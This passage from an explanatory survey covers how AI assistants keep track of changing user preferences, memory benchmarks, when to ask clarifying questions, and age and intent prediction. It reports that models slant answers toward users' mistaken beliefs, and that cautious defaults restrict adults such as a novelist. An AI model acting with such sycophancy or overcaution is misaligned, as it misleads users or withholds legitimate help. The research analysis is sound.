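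The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that took place and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this standard. The share would have been 69.6% with a one-point threshold and 6.6% with a four-point threshold, so how often preferences appear to change depends heavily on the threshold.

The events that met the three-point standard moved 2.6 of the six ratings on average, so about 8% of all event-related preferences shifted in this way. If such an event happened every four months, a related preference would change at about 2% a month. That happens to match the rate in the example above, but the estimate is shaky. People often answer the same question differently on two occasions, as the survey on financial risk showed, so some of the shifts were probably noise. Ratings linked to events that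 participants had cancelled or postponed could have shown how many, but Li and colleagues left those events out of this calculation. The participants were also unusual, since nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

If preference changes cluster around events, a constant monthly rate of change is too simple. An assistant that learns of a new job or a move should immediately lower its confidence in related preferences. If an event has an 8% chance of reversing a preference, a belief held at 0.90 should fall to 0.84 when the user mentions the event, the same drop as after four silent months. It shouldn't fall much further without more evidence, because most of the events in the study had little effect on preferences.

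### Passing states and lasting tendencies

Part of the dilemma comes from using a single estimate for things that change at different speeds. *Why Good Experience Can End Joint Activity* (2026), a theoretical paper about whether two people keep doing something together, separates a person's current preference from their type, meaning how often they tend to have that preference. The preference persists from one day to the next with probability $\gamma$. Otherwise, the person forms a new one based on their type.

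The same model works for Ana's hurry in March. Let $h_t$ be the probability that she is in a hurry on day $t$, and let $\pi$ be the share of days on which she usually is. Then

$$h_{t+1} = \gamma\,h_t + (1-\gamma)\,\pi$$

Suppose $\pi$ is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is 0.8. If she is certainly in a hurry today, the probability that she will be in a hurry is 0.84 tomorrow, 0.37 in a week and 0.20 in a month. By July, knowing about the deadline in March doesn't help predict whether she is in a hurry, whereas a well-supported belief about her general taste would hardly have weakened.

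An assistant that keeps both estimates can respond to a mood without substantially revising its long-term view of the user. A request for brevity on Monday would change its answers for the rest of the week, but only slightly change what it expects in July. The dilemma remains, because a lasting change looks like a mood when it begins. If Ana's requests for detail continue through November and across unrelated subjects, a passing mood becomes less likely to explain them.

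### Changes the user never mentions

Li and colleagues built the HorizonBench test because researchers can't tell from real conversations whether or when a user's preferences changed. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, averaging about 4,300 messages per user. Life events sometimes changed a user's preferences, and the user mentioned the event but not the new preference. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct frameworks. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. The model being tested has to choose which of five replies suits her best, and one of the five suits her old preference.

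The test has 4,245 questions. The researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the history, fewer than one in ten of the candidates. This removes questions with an obvious answer, but it also lets scores fall below the 20% expected from guessing, as they did for ten of the 25 models in the main comparison. The best of the 25, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%.

That score is a poor measure of how well a model keeps up with changing preferences. Averaged over the 25 models, accuracy was 25.1% for preferences that had changed and 27.9% for those that hadn't. All 25 did worse on changed preferences, but the difference is small, so most of the errors must have other causes.

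Li and colleagues also emphasize that the models tended to choose outdated preferences when they answered incorrectly. The old preference accounted for 29.2% of wrong answers, compared with 25% if errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong options. But this excess came almost entirely from questions generated by OpenAI's o3 model, where the share was 38.2%. For questions from the other two generators, it was 25.7% and 24.6%.

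A smaller experiment with two newer models gives stronger evidence. It used 200 questions about changed preferences and varied what the models could read:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

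GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon often missed a change in preference that the conversations only implied. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. That sentence also named the new preference, which might have made the right option easy to spot, but a paraphrase that didn't name it raised accuracy almost as much. Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so finding the evidence wasn't the models' main problem.

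The last row matters most for assistants with persistent memory, which often work from notes. Both models were instructed to record any preference that had changed and why, but they still did worse with their own notes than with the conversations. Gemini 4 Argon lost 16 points. If a model doesn't recognize a change while writing a note, the note may leave out evidence the model needs later.

Searching old conversations didn't help either. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on changed preferences when it had the whole history, but only 40% to 43% when software gave it ten messages from that history instead. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than picking messages at random. For example, a conversation about becoming chief executive shares few words with a question about being respected or liked.

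How much a model should infer from such events is debatable. Three people read the old preference and the user's messages about the event, then chose among five possible new preferences. The majority picked the intended one in 87% of 60 cases. In the rest, most readers did not find the "correct" change in the evidence. Some chief executives still enjoy Socratic discussion, so an assistant that remained unsure would often be reasoning well, but a multiple-choice question gives no credit for uncertainty.

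### Old notes that nothing contradicts

The same problem affects facts and routines. In *STALE*, a test from May 2026, Chao, Bai and colleagues call it *implicit conflict*: a later remark makes an earlier belief invalid without explicitly contradicting it. In a co-referential conflict, both remarks concern the same thing, as when a user says she lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one thing undermines a belief about another, as when a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg.

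The benchmark has 400 such scenarios in histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and tests each in three ways. For the cyclist, the first test is a question about whether the user still commutes by bike (*state resolution*). The second is a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and the model should reject that assumption (*premise resistance*). The third is a request for a commute plan for the week, which should take the injury into account without a reminder (*implicit policy adaptation*). The table gives the percentage of correct responses, averaged over both kinds of conflict.

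| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Implicit policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

The best model without a special memory system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. When asked directly, it recognized 69% of propagated conflicts and 92% of co-referential ones. But even when models could recognize that a belief was outdated, they usually went along with a question that assumed the belief was still true.

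The low scores for premise resistance may exaggerate the problem. The statement that the user rides every day comes after the news of the broken leg, so a model could reasonably infer that the leg has healed. The best response might be to ask whether it has. Producing a maintenance plan without mentioning the injury is harder to defend.

Chao and colleagues also examined where LightMem, an existing memory system, went wrong. In the first two tests, its search found the new evidence in 77.5% of cases. Even then, it failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the questions with a false premise. In the third test, it failed 79% of the time when it had found the evidence. The problem began when LightMem stored the new information. In 60.5% of cases, the old note was among the three entries it retrieved for comparison, but it marked only 3.3% of these old notes as needing an update. Without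 an update, both notes stayed in memory with nothing to show which was current.

Outdated notes can be worse than no notes. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, a newsletter sponsored by a memory company, cites a test in which an agent that only added notes scored 0.21 after facts had changed. An agent without memory scored 0.31, and one that retired outdated notes scored 0.95. The test involved a full reversal, the situation where retiring notes helps most.

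### Revising old notes when new ones arrive

CUPMem, the system in the last row of the table, is Chao and colleagues' own prototype. It resolves conflicts when new information arrives instead of relying on the model to detect them while answering. It extracts possible changes from a new conversation, then uses a language model to review the old notes they might affect and either keep each note, mark it as outdated, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown.

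To find those notes, CUPMem sorts its notes into a fixed set of areas of life and uses a language model to work out which other areas a change in one could affect. If a user reports an injury, for example, it checks notes about commuting, even if the user didn't mention a bike. When answering later questions, it treats only active notes as current and uses outdated ones as history. If the current state is unknown, it doesn't fall back on the old one.

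CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The gain came mainly from the first two tests. On the third, which is closest to how people actually use an assistant, CUPMem scored 37.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 63.0%, so CUPMem still failed to account for the change in most ordinary requests. A stronger model might do better with the same notes. CUPMem could also miss changes outside its fixed set of areas.

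A more basic problem is that every scenario in the benchmark contains a real change. A system that dropped old beliefs at the slightest hint would not be penalized, so STALE measures whether a system updates its beliefs but not whether it keeps those that still hold. In one scenario, a user who has got used to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The benchmark treats this as showing that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on vacation. A fair test also needs odd remarks that should not change a belief. HorizonBench partly meets this need by asking about unchanged preferences, and *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives roughly 10% of its simulated users no changes.

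Some changes are also temporary. The cyclist's leg will probably heal within months, and then the old note about commuting will be useful again. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) describes StateGraph, a memory system that builds on CUPMem's approach and has a separate category for temporary exceptions. It can also classify a relation between two notes as uncertain. When it updates a belief, it keeps the older version and its source. StateGraph could have recorded Ana's requests in March as a temporary exception, but only if it had connected them with her deadline.

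### Beliefs stored with their evidence

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes notes that include more of this information. Each note has four fields: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations where it applies, and its status. Ana's could read *prefers short answers | evidence: five requests in one week of March | scope: catalogue deadline | status: active*. A model that read this in July would have good reason to give her a full answer about the lease.

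The status field separates changes that other systems often merge. A claim is marked superseded when the user now wants something else, and retracted when she has asked the assistant to stop using it. A retracted claim may still be true. Software that deletes or overwrites the old note loses this distinction.

Lu and colleagues start from a general version of the two-state model. For a finite list of possible preferences, it gives the new probability of each possibility $x$ from the latest observation $e$ and the old probabilities:

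$$B_{\text{new}}(x) \propto P(e \mid x)\sum_{y} P(y \to x)\,B_{\text{old}}(y)$$

Here $P(y \to x)$ is the probability that the user's preferences have moved from $y$ to $x$ since the last observation. Like the change rate, the sum accounts for possible changes in the user's preferences before the new observation is applied. HabitusMem doesn't calculate this sum. A language model with nine billion parameters writes its records in words, without probabilities or change rates. The model that reads the records has to judge whether a claim from March still holds in October.

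The system writes new records from the raw conversations whenever the history or the request changes. This prevents the problem described in the previous section, where repeated rewriting locks in an early summary. However, it requires running the model an extra time and keeping the conversations. The model may also miss some of the evidence if there is a limit on how much it can read.

On a test with 5,000 questions, including some about changed preferences and requests to forget, one large model answered 53.7% correctly with the system, 48.9% with the best competing memory system, and 56.9% when it read the full history. Little of the gain seems to come from tracking change. When the researchers left out the training examples on updating beliefs, the first model's accuracy rose slightly to 54.4%, and a second model's fell from 48.4% to 47.3%. Removing the evidence, scope and status fields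 from the records lowered accuracy by only one or two points. Hiding the current request from the writer lowered it much more, to 40.0%. The results are therefore better evidence for choosing notes to suit the question than for the four-part format.

A small set of constructed examples tested the fields more directly, with ten questions of each type. When a newer preference had replaced an old one, both models that read the records answered nine of ten questions correctly. When the user had retracted a preference, the records included the retraction in all ten cases, but one model took it into account only once and the other twice. When a preference applied only when the user was with a partner, one model correctly ignored it in all ten questions about being alone, and the other did so in only two.

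### When the old preference stays in view

Keeping the history of a belief lets an assistant date a change and undo a mistaken one, but it also leaves the old preference where a model may use it. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models a series of updates to the same item and asked for the latest value. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, 331 of 333 wrong answers were earlier values of that item. A model that makes this kind of error can still hold the update. In a related test on preferences, when the model answered with an old value, a probe of its internal activity gave the current value an average probability of 85%.

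The position of the old value mattered too. When the researchers moved a mention of it closer to the question, with wording that clearly placed it in the past, the share of Qwen's answers that gave the old value rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave the old value in either case. Newer models also cope well with ordinary updates. Four reasoning models each found the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 planning problems with revised constraints. But strong models still made many errors after long chains of changes. After reading logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state for 9 of 40 questions and Claude Opus 4.8 for 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the final state directly.

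This favors storing the history but showing the answering model only what is current, unless the question is about the past. Retracted preferences are harder. Lu and colleagues argue for showing them, because a model can't recognize and avoid a preference it has never seen, but in their constructed examples the models mostly used the retracted preference anyway. Superseded preferences are easier. The software could store Ana's requests for brevity and her later requests for detail, with their dates, and put only the resulting estimate and its probability in the prompt.

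## When to use a belief and when to ask

Even an accurate, up-to-date belief about Ana shouldn't affect every answer she gets. Her work on exhibition catalogues, for example, has no bearing on a question about her sore knee. Deciding whether to hold a belief is therefore separate from deciding whether to use it. An assistant that loads the same notes into every conversation leaves the model to decide which ones to use. If a belief is relevant but uncertain, the assistant can ask Ana instead of relying on it.

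### Memories in the wrong place

PersistBench, a test from February 2026, measures how well models select which memories to use. Pulipaka and colleagues used a language model to write 500 requests, each with 4 to 16 memories about an invented user. In 200 of the requests, some memories come from a part of the user's life unrelated to the question, such as notes about schooldays when the question is about health. If these memories affect the answer, the test counts this as *cross-domain leakage*.

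Another 200 requests call for an objective answer, but the memories include a belief or trait of the user's. A model fails if it slants the answer to agree with the user, which is a form of *sycophancy* (putting agreement ahead of accuracy). The last 100 requests need a memory for a good answer, so a model can't do well by ignoring every memory.

A separate language model judged the replies of 18 models. Each model answered the first two kinds of request three times, and one bad reply was enough to fail. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 98% for sycophancy. When only the first reply was counted, the medians were 28% and 87%. The table gives failure rates in percent for five of the models.

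| Model | Leakage, first reply | Leakage, any of three | Sycophancy, first reply | Sycophancy, any of three | Helpful memory missed or partly used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 36.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 18.0 | 76.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 7.0 | 13.0 | 69.5 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5 | 59.5 | 95.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4 | 55.0 | 86.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 |

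Models that used helpful memories well weren't necessarily good at ignoring unhelpful ones. Gemini 3 Pro rarely missed a helpful memory, but memories biased nearly all its answers to the requests that tested for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 let unhelpful memories affect its answers least often, but it missed or only partly used helpful ones in 23% of cases.

These failures are probably much rarer in everyday use, because the researchers searched for requests that made several other models fail. The judge was also strict about leakage. In a sample that a person checked, about a third of the replies it had marked as failures were acceptable.

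Still, two control experiments suggest that the memories caused most of the failures. When models received a different user's memories, leakage fell to 2–20% and sycophancy to 6–42%. With no memories, five models failed about 30% of the sycophancy requests.

Filtering memories beforehand can reduce their misuse, but it can also remove memories the model needs. When a separate model chose which memories to include, average leakage fell from 50% to 31%, but sycophancy hardly changed, probably because a user's opinion on a subject looks relevant to any question about it. A strict filter that kept only memories close in meaning to the request eliminated leakage and cut sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But the failure rate rose from 20% to 97% on requests that needed a memory. Instructing models to distinguish relevant memories from irrelevant ones, and not to treat a user's opinions as facts, balanced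 these problems better, though most of that gain came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Notes that keep only the user's side

Some sycophancy comes from how software writes its notes. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Writer, simulated conversations in which a user held a mistaken view and the assistant politely corrected it. A model then answered a question on the same matter, using either the whole conversation or only the notes that a commercial memory system had made from it. The researchers counted how often the model switched to the user's mistaken answer on questions it had got right without any history.

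The reported 25-fold increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is correct, but it is the largest of 30 comparisons. On moral questions, this model switched in 1.6% of cases when it read the whole conversation and in 40.2% when it read notes from Mem0, one of three memory systems in the study. With the other two, it switched in 22.3% and 15.9% of cases. On science and medicine, Mem0 raised the rate only from 3.0% to 6.8%.

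The ratio is large mainly because the baseline is low. Kimi K2.5 had a bigger absolute increase on moral questions, from 16.2% to 69.8%, but that is only about a fourfold rise. Across the five models, Mem0 added 35 to 54 percentage points on moral questions. The effects on science and medicine were much smaller, and one model did slightly better with one of the memory systems than with the full conversation.

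The baseline model read the same conversation in full, so the increase must come from turning the conversation into notes and from how the software presents them. Mem0 kept little more than one short note per moral conversation and tended to leave out the assistant's correction. Its rate was almost the same whether the assistant had agreed with the user (43.7%) or firmly objected (42.1%), but fell to 6.9% when the user conceded.

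Suppose Ana said in March that tenants can always leave with a month's notice, and the assistant replied that it depends on the lease. If the software saved only *Ana thinks a month's notice is enough*, she could get a worse answer in July than if it had saved nothing.

Replacing the notes with summaries that covered both sides of the conversation cut the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%, without reducing recall of facts on a separate test. A warning that memories may contain misconceptions cut it only to 26.5%. The same influence that makes notes harmful can also help. When the user was right, the notes corrected most of the moral answers a model had initially got wrong.

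### Whether people prefer personalized answers

In both studies, the researchers decided what counted as misuse. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) instead relies on users' own judgments. Its 87 participants supplied requests they had made to ChatGPT, along with memories from their chats and recent lives. For each request, they compared two answers from the same model, only one of which drew on their memories.

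| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer with memories | Preferred answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories wherever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The participants had no consistent preference for personalized answers, and they liked these answers least when the model used memories most freely. The researchers chose pairs of answers that differed substantially because of the memories, so the results don't cover requests where memory changes little.

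Automatic judges chose answers personalized from memory much more often than people did. On the 291 pairs where participants had a clear preference, participants chose the personalized answer 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, chose it 67% of the time, and a standard reward model (a program that scores answers for use in training) chose it 81% of the time. A company that tuned its assistant to score well with such a judge would probably personalize too much.

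The researchers then trained a small statistical model on the participants' choices. It predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences of people whose choices it hadn't seen, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2. It scored responses higher for using relevant memories and lower for making unwarranted assumptions about the user. But the two strongest predictors were headings and length, and the model still reached 67.0% without any information about memory use. It was also trained only on immediate reactions. In July, Ana might well have preferred the three-sentence answer about her lease, because she didn't yet know what it left out.

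### The rule for asking

Suppose that a belief matters to an answer and that one question would settle whether it is true. Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant's best choice without asking would be right for the user. Let $L$ be the cost of getting it wrong and $c$ the cost of asking, including the interruption. The assistant should ask when

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

Suppose Ana asks a question about printing, and there is a 60% probability that she prefers short answers. If she gets a short answer but wanted more, she spends about 30 seconds asking again, so a short answer loses her an average of 0.4 × 30 = 12 seconds. If answering a question about length would take her 15 seconds, the assistant shouldn't ask.

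If the assistant doesn't ask Ana about the lease, it should give the long answer, even though that is the less probable guess, because missing the notice period could harm her far more than reading a long answer. The long answer has a 60% chance of wasting two minutes, an expected loss of 72 seconds, so a 15-second question looks worthwhile.

But asking Ana how long an answer she wants wouldn't ensure that she learns about the notice period. She doesn't know about it, so she might say "short, please" and get the same three sentences. She would be better off with a short answer that includes the notice period. Her taste for brevity doesn't justify leaving out a serious risk.

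Dietary restrictions show how much the harm from a mistake matters. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to order her lunch, and it is 98% sure that she can eat nuts. If it is wrong, she could end up in hospital. Even if she lost only one day, the expected loss would be 2% of 24 hours, or 29 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If it were 98% sure that she is allergic, it should leave out nuts without asking, because a mistake would only make her lunch slightly duller.

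A question rarely settles everything. The *value of information* is how much better the assistant's decision would be, on average, with the answer than without it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate it for a question $q$ as

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

Here $b$ is the assistant's current belief, $b_y$ is its belief after the answer $y$, and $V$ is the expected benefit of the best action under a given belief. If the result is greater than $c$, the assistant should ask. If no answer would change what the assistant does, the question has no value, even if it would reveal a lot about the user. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

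An answer can also be useful in many later conversations. If the same uncertainty will arise $n$ times, the assistant should ask when $n(1-p)L > c$. Asking Ana about length isn't worth 15 seconds for a single printing question, but over 100 similar questions it would save her 100 × 12 seconds, or 20 minutes. The saving is smaller if she would soon have corrected the assistant anyway, or if her preference changes. If her preference has a 2% chance of changing each month, her answer would still save her 61% as much time per conversation after a year.

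The assistant gets that benefit only if it asks about the future. If it had asked in March, "Should I keep answers short after the catalogue is finished?", the answer would have helped in July, whereas "Short or long?" would have produced just another request for brevity.

### Training models to ask

Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the value of their questions. The models guessed an animal for 1 point or diagnosed a disease for 10, with the same penalty per question. In their example, the rule based on estimated value kept the model asking about a disease for several rounds after a rule based on confidence alone would have stopped it.

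The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. But when the penalty for asking was highest, it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. The model had probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on cooking tasks for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. The method satisfied 56% to 59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many. More reasoning was not a substitute for the method, since reasoning models at higher effort settings asked for very little clarification in a separate test with ambiguous questions.

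An informative question isn't always valuable. In the test with ambiguous questions, two methods that tried to reduce uncertainty about the user's meaning were about as accurate as one that estimated the value of each question. But with one of the models, the first two asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) takes the same view in its test of AI agents, valuing a question by how much worse the final plan could be if the answer stayed unknown.

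In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (November 2026), Li, Chang and Garcia trained a small model to imitate a program that asks informative questions. Like the Bayesian Assistant in the flight experiment, the program updates its probabilities after each answer, but it also picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. In one task, it asks a simulated user to compare ten pairs of familiar films, then recommends one of 40 films the user hasn't seen.

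The small model, Llama 3.1 8B, picked the user's favorite among the 40 films 3.2% of the time before training and 34.5% afterwards, close to the program's 41.0%. When it instead learned to imitate a program that asked random questions, it reached only 17.6%. The model also had to learn to write down its beliefs. When its training examples contained only questions and recommendations, it found the favorite 8.5% of the time. Its questions still gathered much of the information it needed, but it couldn't turn the answers into a good recommendation.

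The researchers also trained the model on two tasks and tested it on a third, where it did no better than before training. The flight training described earlier, by contrast, partly carried over to hotels and shopping. The film task also allowed exactly ten questions without penalty, so the model learned what to ask but not whether a question was worth asking.

### Remembering how much to ask

Some people mind questions more than others, so an assistant also needs a belief about how much a particular user minds being asked. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether assistants remember how users want to be consulted. For example, one user may want to confirm every message before the assistant sends it, while another may not.

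The four simulated users were based on characters from two American television comedies, with names and other identifying details changed. Each had 14 preferences about how the assistant should behave, set separately for work and personal life. They revealed these preferences only by reacting to the assistant over 99 sessions.

Assistants without memory chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, versus 45.2% for random choice. Those that read a full file of notes reached 59.2%. Three systems that searched their stored memories for relevant passages did no better than assistants without memory. Their searches found an applicable preference in only 7 of 334 sampled cases. They mostly found records of earlier tasks rather than records of how the user had reacted to the assistant's behavior.

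When a user's preferences for work and personal life differed, assistants with the file of notes got both right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for assistants without memory. They often applied a preference from one context to the other. If Ana told such an assistant to stop checking with her before it emailed the printer, it might also stop checking before it wrote to her landlord.

When Li and colleagues told the models the correct setting, the models chose it at least 96% of the time but didn't always act on it. Some that had correctly chosen a terse style still wrote too much. Others guessed missing details that they were supposed to get from the user.

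### Annoyance, unreliable answers and visible defaults

Questions can annoy people, so 15 seconds may understate the burden of asking. Earlier research that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites found that interruptions do more harm at some moments than at others. A question that barely bothers Ana on a quiet afternoon could bother her much more an hour before her deadline. The tenth question in a row is probably also more irritating than the first, although Dong and colleagues count every question equally for simplicity. Questions can intrude on privacy too. Asking Ana whether she avoids alcohol for medical reasons could bother her more than an unsuitable wine recommendation. These are good reasons to use a higher value of $c$, but they don't undermine the rule.

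Another objection is that the user's answer may be wrong. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 of their comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Suppose each person has a stable preference, and each judgment matches it with probability $a$, independently of the other. Two judgments then agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. This is 0.68 when $a$ is 0.8, so by this estimate one judgment in five was wrong.

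If Ana's answers are also right 80% of the time, a question is worth less than the simple rule implies. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that she prefers short answers, and that either kind of error causes a loss of $L$. Without asking, the expected loss is $0.40L$. Her answer would lower it to $0.20L$, so the question is worth half as much as one she would always answer correctly.

If the assistant is already 88% sure that Ana prefers short answers, it gains nothing by asking her. Even if she said she preferred long ones, the probability that she prefers short ones would fall only to 65%, so the assistant would still answer briefly. Other kinds of question may get more reliable answers than these comparisons did. In the financial advice audit, a question about a specific discrepancy worked very well, though the replies were scripted. But users may have reasons to lie, for instance about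 their age.

A visible default may serve the user better than either a silent guess or a question. The assistant acts on its best guess, states what it has assumed and makes it easy to correct. For example, it could end a reply with "I've kept this short; say 'more' for details." Let $v$ be the probability that the user notices a wrong guess and $k$ the cost of correcting it. The expected cost of the default is then

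$$(1-p)\,\bigl[\,v\,k + (1-v)\,L\,\bigr]$$

For the printing question, Ana would almost certainly notice if she needed more, and typing "more" might take 10 seconds. The expected time lost by not asking is 0.4 × 10 = 4 seconds, much less than the 15 seconds a question takes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found a similar advantage in a test with one small model. When simulated users could correct an answer afterwards, the value-of-information method asked fewer questions, and its total number of questions and corrections fell, while the total rose for every other method.

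However, those simulated users knew what they wanted and could recognize an answer that missed it. Ana couldn't tell in July that the notice period was missing. If the assistant had stated its default only as "I've kept this short", that would have raised $v$ a little, but "I've left out notice periods, deposits and repairs" would have shown her what to ask about. When the assistant orders her lunch, it has to state its assumption about nuts before placing the order, and if she might overlook it, the assistant should wait for her reply.

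## Judging age, distress and harmful intent

When an assistant misjudges how long a user likes answers to be, it usually wastes a little of their time. Mistaking a child for an adult, missing that a user is suicidal, or treating an innocent person as dangerous can do much more harm. Always being cautious or always being trusting doesn't remove the risk. If an assistant refuses to tell a worried father how much of a medicine is an overdose, his child may suffer, but if it tells someone who plans to hurt themselves or others, someone may die.

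The assistant may also never find out whether it was right. After a refusal, someone who planned to hurt a neighbor may give up or look elsewhere, but so may a novelist, and the assistant sees only that the conversation ended. Asking the user often settles a question of taste, but it helps less here because people who intend harm have a reason to lie.

### When the condition is rare

Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 intends to hurt someone, and that half of these users send a certain kind of message, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. They are then 100 times more likely to send one. The table shows the results for a million users.

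| | Intend harm | Don't intend harm |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,900 |
| Sent one such message | 50 | about 5,000 |
| Also gave a second, independent signal of equal strength | 25 | about 25 |

After one message, the probability that the sender intends harm is 50 in 5,050, or about 1%. A likelihood ratio of 100 is very strong evidence, but innocent users are so numerous that they still send nearly all such messages. A second, equally strong signal raises the probability to about 50% if it is independent of the first.

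A woman writing a murder mystery asks how quickly a poison acts, and the next day how a coroner would detect it. Like Ana's five requests in one week, these questions have a common cause, so they are not independent evidence. Suppose that 40% of innocent people who ask the first question go on to ask the second, compared with 50% of those who intend harm. The second question then has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 and raises the probability that she intends harm from 1% to 1.2%. Software that treated the questions as independent would put that probability at 50% and might treat her as a probable murderer. A threat against a real person, made in a conversation unrelated to the book, would be much closer to independent evidence.

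A probability of 1% can still justify doing something. Let $p$ be the probability that the user intends harm, $H$ the harm that a precaution would prevent if she does, and $F$ the harm it would do if she doesn't. The precaution is worthwhile when

$$p\,H > (1-p)\,F$$

At 1%, $H$ must be more than 99 times $F$. Leaving an exact lethal dose out of the answer probably meets that standard, since the novelist hardly needs the exact dose. Banning her account probably doesn't, because she could lose months of work on the book and a dangerous user could open another account.

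### Age prediction in ChatGPT

About 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, according to The Decoder, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In January 2026, OpenAI began using software to identify their accounts. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the software uses: how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use, and the user's stated age. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation.

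Like the novelist's questions, these signals aren't always independent. If Ana helped her niece with algebra every afternoon, both the topic and the time would suggest a teenager.

When the system isn't confident about a user's age or lacks information, OpenAI defaults to the safer experience, with less graphic violence, violent role play and similar material. This implies that restricting an adult is a smaller mistake than exposing a child. That seems right for most adults, but the restriction could be a real loss for the novelist. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* uses helping an adult write a story that depicts a suicide as its example of treating adults like adults. The under-18 protections also reduce depictions of self-harm, so a wrong guess about the novelist's age could leave her without help on such a scene.

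An adult misclassified as a minor can check the account's age category in the settings and correct it through Persona, an outside company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Verification settles a user's age more conclusively than most other questions about a user can be settled, and OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account.

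In January, OpenAI promised misclassified users that they would always have a fast, simple way to confirm their age. According to its current help page, verification isn't available to every account, although adults moved into the teen version by an updated prediction can verify at any time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who object less to the extra step than to giving up more personal details because a chatbot misjudged their age.

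An updated prediction can reclassify a user as a minor even if she has given a date of birth and used the adult version before. A new estimate of whether she likes short answers might reflect a real change in her taste. But an adult cannot become a minor again, so either one of the age estimates was wrong or someone else is using the account.

### Errors that nobody reports

OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rates. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported that the system classified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases. If that is a share of all minors, the system would misclassify about 12 million of the 100 million minors. The figure emerged while OpenAI was planning an "Adult Mode" with erotic content, which it has since postponed indefinitely, and the system may have improved.

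The share of adults misclassified as minors matters just as much, and without it nobody outside the company can tell how often the teen label is right. Suppose ChatGPT has 900 million adult users and 100 million minors, and 88 million of the minors are placed in the teen version. If 1% of the adults are also placed there, they add 9 million accounts, and 91% of the accounts in the teen version belong to minors. If 5% of the adults are misclassified, that share falls to 66%.

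Complaints wouldn't reveal both error rates. An adult stuck in the teen version has a reason to report the mistake, but a 15-year-old with the adult version usually doesn't. A parent who notices can't fix it alone, because only the teenager can complete the verification, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. If OpenAI judged the system by the corrections it received, it would mostly see adults who were wrongly restricted, and might relax the system when too many children were already getting the adult version.

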